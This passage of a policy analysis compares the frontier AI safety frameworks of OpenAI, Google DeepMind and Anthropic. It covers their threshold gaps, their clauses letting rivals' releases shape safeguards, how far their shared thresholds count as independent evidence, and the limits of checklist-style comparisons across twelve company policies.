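| Google | Weapons have a lower tier for significant harm, but cyberattacks and manipulation do not | A model that adds significant but not severe harm crosses a threshold in one domain and none in the others |
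| Anthropic | Compulsory outside review applies only after the automated research threshold, although CB-2 has a similar security recommendation | A heavily redacted report on a model at CB-2 might get no outside review |

Each gap has at least a partial remedy. OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards in other categories too. Google says it may add more TCLs as its understanding develops. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report. But each of these remedies depends on a further decision, whereas crossing a threshold triggers a response automatically.

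OpenAI's two frameworks differ on manipulation and on how much harm counts, but they serve different purposes, so they don't contradict each other. When OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI acknowledges in the new document that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so an auditor has to record which framework a claim comes from.

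### When the response depends on rivals

All three frameworks allow for marginal risk, so the protection a model gets can depend on what rivals have released as well as on what the model can do.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival released such a system without comparable safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group also considers rival models as one factor in judging whether the safeguards on any release are sufficient.

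Google has more freedom, because it can take rivals' models into account before a release and can also consider its security adequate if it matches what others apply to comparable models. If every company used that security rule, they could all meet it by matching one another at a low level. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on such a comparison.

Anthropic requires more explanation. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total.

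Competitors can also make Anthropic stricter. If all competitors with models past the automated research threshold can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their protection, and to delaying its own work until it can. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

Because of these clauses, a company's release decision may not show what it considers the minimum capability. OpenAI could find that Model C had reached High, confirm that the free models lacked comparable safeguards, and release it with less protection than it would otherwise require. Google could do much the same. An auditor who looked only at the releases might think that both companies considered Model C too weak to matter, when they considered it dangerous but easy to replace with another model.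 The auditor should therefore record separately whether the model reached the threshold and whether rivals' models changed the company's response.

Marginal-risk arguments can also leave a whole industry without strong safeguards. In an invented example, three companies have equally dangerous models, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year while all three keep strong safeguards. If any company drops its safeguards, attackers switch to its model and the chance rises to 5%, whatever the others do. Each of the others can then truthfully say that dropping its own safeguards would add no risk. Once all three have done so, no company can lower the risk by acting alone.

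OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival makes a complete erosion of safeguards less likely, but doesn't return risk to its original level. This helps explain the companies' interest in shared standards. Google and Anthropic both write that some protections depend on the whole industry adopting them.

### How much agreement proves

The three companies set thresholds for many of the same risks. All three cover chemical and biological weapons and automated research, and two cover cyberattacks. Other developers cover similar risks. Among the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks and six cover automated AI research.

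The companies have learned from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached its view alone. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and sixteen companies committed to publishing them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its own five criteria for tracking a danger. Google refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and to work by METR and the industry's Frontier Model Forum.

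Agreement among the three companies is stronger evidence if they reached their judgments independently. Suppose a claim about a threshold is as likely to be true as false, and each company has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If all three independently judge it true, the chance that it is true rises to about 93%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is only 70%. The actual companies fall somewhere in between, because they read one another's work but also test their own models.

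The companies' borrowing from one another is most visible in the structure of their frameworks. OpenAI describes a novice as having "a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic was already using the phrase "basic technical background" when OpenAI published its version. That similarity adds little evidence that novices are the right people to worry about. The figures for AI research differ much more, which suggests that the companies chose them separately, but because the figures disagree, they can't support one another either.

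Copying is still sensible when the original idea is good. A common vocabulary makes frameworks easier to compare, and a company that ignored its rivals' work might miss a danger they had found. But copying can also spread mistakes. If all three companies trusted the same kind of question-and-answer test, for instance, they could all overestimate what a novice could do in a laboratory, and their agreement would make the estimate look more reliable than it was.

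### What outside comparisons measure

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve policies by checking each for nine elements and quoting the relevant passages.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
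| Testing a model's full capability | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements in their policies, so the comparison distinguishes them from companies whose policies have fewer, such as Cohere, but not from one another. It records whether an element is present, not how demanding it is, so a twofold threshold for AI research counts the same as a fivefold one. The comparison dates from December 2025 and uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had stricter rules on pausing than the current version.

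Reading one framework closely can reveal problems that a checklist misses. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the new version with earlier ones and with rivals' frameworks, but gives no scores. Its author welcomes the lower tier of thresholds and the stricter security. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators, and the author approves of Google's apparent decision not to do so.

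The post's main criticisms concern what an outsider can check. Its author, too, finds the line between significant and severe harm unclear. The author considers the stealth level arguably the most important of the new levels, but calls its definition "notably vague" and can't tell which tests Google would use to apply it. Two groups of Google staff could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and the framework doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.
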